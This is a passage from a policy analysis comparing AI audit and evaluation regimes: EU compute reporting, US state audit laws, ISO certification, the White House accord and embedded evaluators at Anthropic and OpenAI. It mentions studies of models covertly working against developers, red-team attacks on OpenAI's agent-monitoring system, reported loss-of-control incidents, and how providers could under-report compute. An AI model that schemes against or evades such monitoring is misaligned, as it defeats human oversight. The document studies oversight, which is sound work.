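| EU AI Act | Training compute, energy use, safety tests and serious incidents | The provider; the Commission can run its own evaluation | The provider | The Commission appoints its own experts | Access to the model and source code; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
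| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | How it manages AI risks | The company; a certifier audits | The company | The company | The certifier can withdraw the certificate |
| White House accord | Whether its safety controls work | The company and an outside evaluator | The company | The company | No penalty |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR, inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR | Access similar to an employee's; no legal penalty |
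| OpenAI's four pilots | Topics agreed for each evaluator | The evaluators, inside OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI chose them | Limited to the agreed scope; no legal penalty |

### American state laws

Illinois has the strongest audit requirement. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires an independent third party to audit each large frontier developer (a company behind the most advanced models) every year from 2028. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, update it yearly, and issue a report before deploying a new or modified frontier model. An auditor could check whether a developer had followed its framework, but the audit would cover the June claim only if the developer had promised in that framework to run nothing but M.

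The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that offered input on the Illinois bill, expects auditors to guard their reputations as accounting firms do. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But in Gujarat, the threat of disqualification did not stop widespread false reporting by auditors whom factories chose and paid.

California has begun by regulating AI auditors through two laws, neither of which requires developers to hire one. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 calls for a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027.

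New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and report a serious safety incident to the state within 72 hours. If a 72-hour rule had covered the Medicare break-in, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 15 August instead of 10 September, although a report under New York's law would have gone to the state.

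The fines are small for companies of this size. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue. Without an outside audit, the state also depends on the developer to recognise and report incidents.

### Training compute in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a measurement of infrastructure. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The company that puts the model on the market must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also document how much computing and energy the training used.

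The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 describe two ways to estimate the computing. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's maximum operations per second and U the average share of that maximum it achieved. Suppose each of the operator's 1,000 chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40 per cent of that. In June they would perform about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold. They would take about 289 days to reach that threshold and nearly eight years to reach New York's.

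The other method estimates training compute from the model's size and training data. For common designs, training takes roughly 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 4.2 trillion tokens would just cross the European threshold.

The Commission can compare the two estimates and ask about a large difference. But the provider supplies all the figures, so the estimates could agree and still be false. If the chips achieved 40 per cent of their maximum and the provider reported 30 per cent, a run of 10²⁵ operations would appear as 7.5 × 10²⁴ and fall below the threshold. The guidelines also accept an error of up to 30 per cent, so even an honest provider could estimate a run to be just under the threshold when it was just over.

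The Commission can designate a model without waiting for a notification, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to enforce these duties. If a provider's documents don't show whether it complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the interface that customers' software uses, or access to the source code. It can fine a provider that refuses or supplies misleading information.

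Unlike the state laws described here, this power lets a public authority create its own evidence. If M were covered, the Commission could test whether it gave dangerous answers. The result would help in deciding whether to approve M, but it would not show whether the chips ran M in June.

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice that helps providers show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but it doesn't specify what that means in practice.

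### Certified management systems

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Certifiers check that the organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. The certificate covers the management system and doesn't establish that any particular model is safe. An operator could hold the certificate and still run another model on 9 June, if the certifier's sample of records didn't include that job.

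ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including their competence and, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* notes, their impartiality. It builds on an older standard that requires a certifier to wait two years before certifying a company it has advised on its management system. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The company still chooses and pays its certifier, so the arrangement would score at most 2 out of 3 on the paper's scale for control of the auditor.

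### Chip location

At the start of December 2026, no American law required location verification for chips, and the Chip Security Act was still before Congress. The nearest thing to a requirement is NVIDIA's plan to impose location checks on some foreign cloud providers. The plan would change custody, but it covers only NVIDIA's chips and checks only their location, not which model they run.

### The White House accord

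On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is one page long and imposes no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding".

Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment, including for signs that they are hacking other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator will each check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

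The White House AI accord commits a company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves.

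Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a critical gap in the accord, which doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its safety controls, agree on a narrow scope that left out the main risks, and publish a favourable report. Both this developer and one that gave a demanding evaluator wide access would have kept their promise. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review.

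Desai heads Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business if companies had to use accredited assessors. Her reading of the accord is still correct, because the auditor clause uses "independent" without defining it. The ISO standards bar certifiers from assessing their own recent advice, and the accord has no equivalent rule.

The accord followed another voluntary federal scheme. An executive order of 2 June lets the government spend up to a month examining the most advanced models for national-security risks before their release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework behind the order. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the review process must be public. While the framework stays confidential, outsiders can't tell what the government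 examines or which records it keeps.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Before the accord, Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators, in an essay that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. The evaluators would spend months inside a company with roughly an employee's access, so that they could follow a model's training as well as test the finished product.

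Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture's staff will test models and their safeguards and speak directly to employees, and that each company may also work with others. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, which creates a conflict of interest, and their existing business relationship creates another. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that other evaluators have argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

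The agreement with METR is stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

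Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three levels:

- At the first level, they investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, is at this level.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
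- At the third, where METR is, they have employee-like access and similar rights to publish.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. This is a considerable concession, because Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what evaluators published. METR has since published reviews of the parts of Anthropic's August risk report on misaligned behaviour and automated research.

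If METR had the same access to the operator in June, its staff could search the job logs themselves and ask the engineer on duty about 9 June. They could not reproduce customers' requests to confirm that M had answered them, because that requires the customers' text. Their search would also depend on logs that the operator's administrators could edit, unless an outsider held a commitment to those logs.

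### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay can protect the public if a report would reveal a weakness that someone could exploit.

On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for scope, on-site security, disputes and conflicts of interest. The tasks differ considerably:

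- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether they have done so, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for harmful behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can set its own priorities within that run.
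- Transluce has six weeks to examine whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough. The two also intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, covering how test results affect decisions to release a model.
- Goodfire will use tools that look inside models to help OpenAI find and correct problems during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Goodfire's work is closer to a supplier's than an auditor's. The commentator thezvi makes the same point in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and notes a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

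Apollo's terms still let OpenAI limit what Apollo can learn and publish. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may interview, and Apollo must send follow-up questions about confidential information through the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information because of security, trade secrets or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. It can also limit the supporting evidence that Apollo publishes.

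Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it, which is self-attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that another model ran on 9 June, Apollo could publish that only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found the job in a log. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

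Altman's pledge went further than these agreements. thezvi points out that the pilots are short, give no access to the company's internal messaging system, and don't check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also see the terms as a retreat. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each evaluator. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

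OpenAI says the pilots support its commitments under the accord, and they probably do, because the accord requires so little. The work that best fits the auditor clause is a test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking that system and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI and METR have a preliminary agreement to do a broader test, but as of November they had not agreed on its scope.

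### The case for leaving it voluntary

Trump presented the accord as evidence that the companies understand they have to police themselves. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he said, as quoted in ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that commitments from every major American laboratory should give people more confidence in the technology. The companies present outside evaluation as a way to improve safety without slowing development.

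Anthropic's more specific argument for using evaluators is that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of the information could help criminals or competitors. An evaluator can read that information in confidence and publish a reasoned conclusion. This is a good reason to admit evaluators, but it applies equally to a compulsory scheme with rules on confidentiality.

A better reason to delay detailed legislation is that evaluators don't yet know how to do much of the work. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. A law that fixed today's methods could make companies repeat poor tests for years. Voluntary arrangements can also start quickly. METR was at work inside Anthropic about two weeks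 after the accord, while Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028.

But a legislature can require access and independence without prescribing a test. The accord's signatories accept that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until then, if a company drops an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, the public can only criticise the company.

Lawsuits are another way to obtain records, because a judge can order a company to hand over what a voluntary evaluator could only request. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. However, a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a court order cannot restore logs the company has already deleted.

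### Reading records or holding them

The Illinois auditor, the ISO certifier and the evaluators under the accord can meet their obligations by reading records that the company made and stored. New York's state office will see less, since it receives only the company's reports. The European Commission can test a model itself, and the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can run experiments, but the company still keeps the records of what its machines did before the Commission or the evaluators arrived.

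None of these rules requires an outside power meter, a network tap, hardware attestation or a commitment held by someone else. Only NVIDIA's location checks give custody of the record to another party, the company that sold the chips.

The Illinois auditors could ask the developer to send Merkle roots of its logs to an outside custodian, although the law doesn't require it. This would cost very little. The developer would have to begin before the period under audit, because an auditor who arrives in 2028 can't create a commitment to the logs as they stood in 2027.
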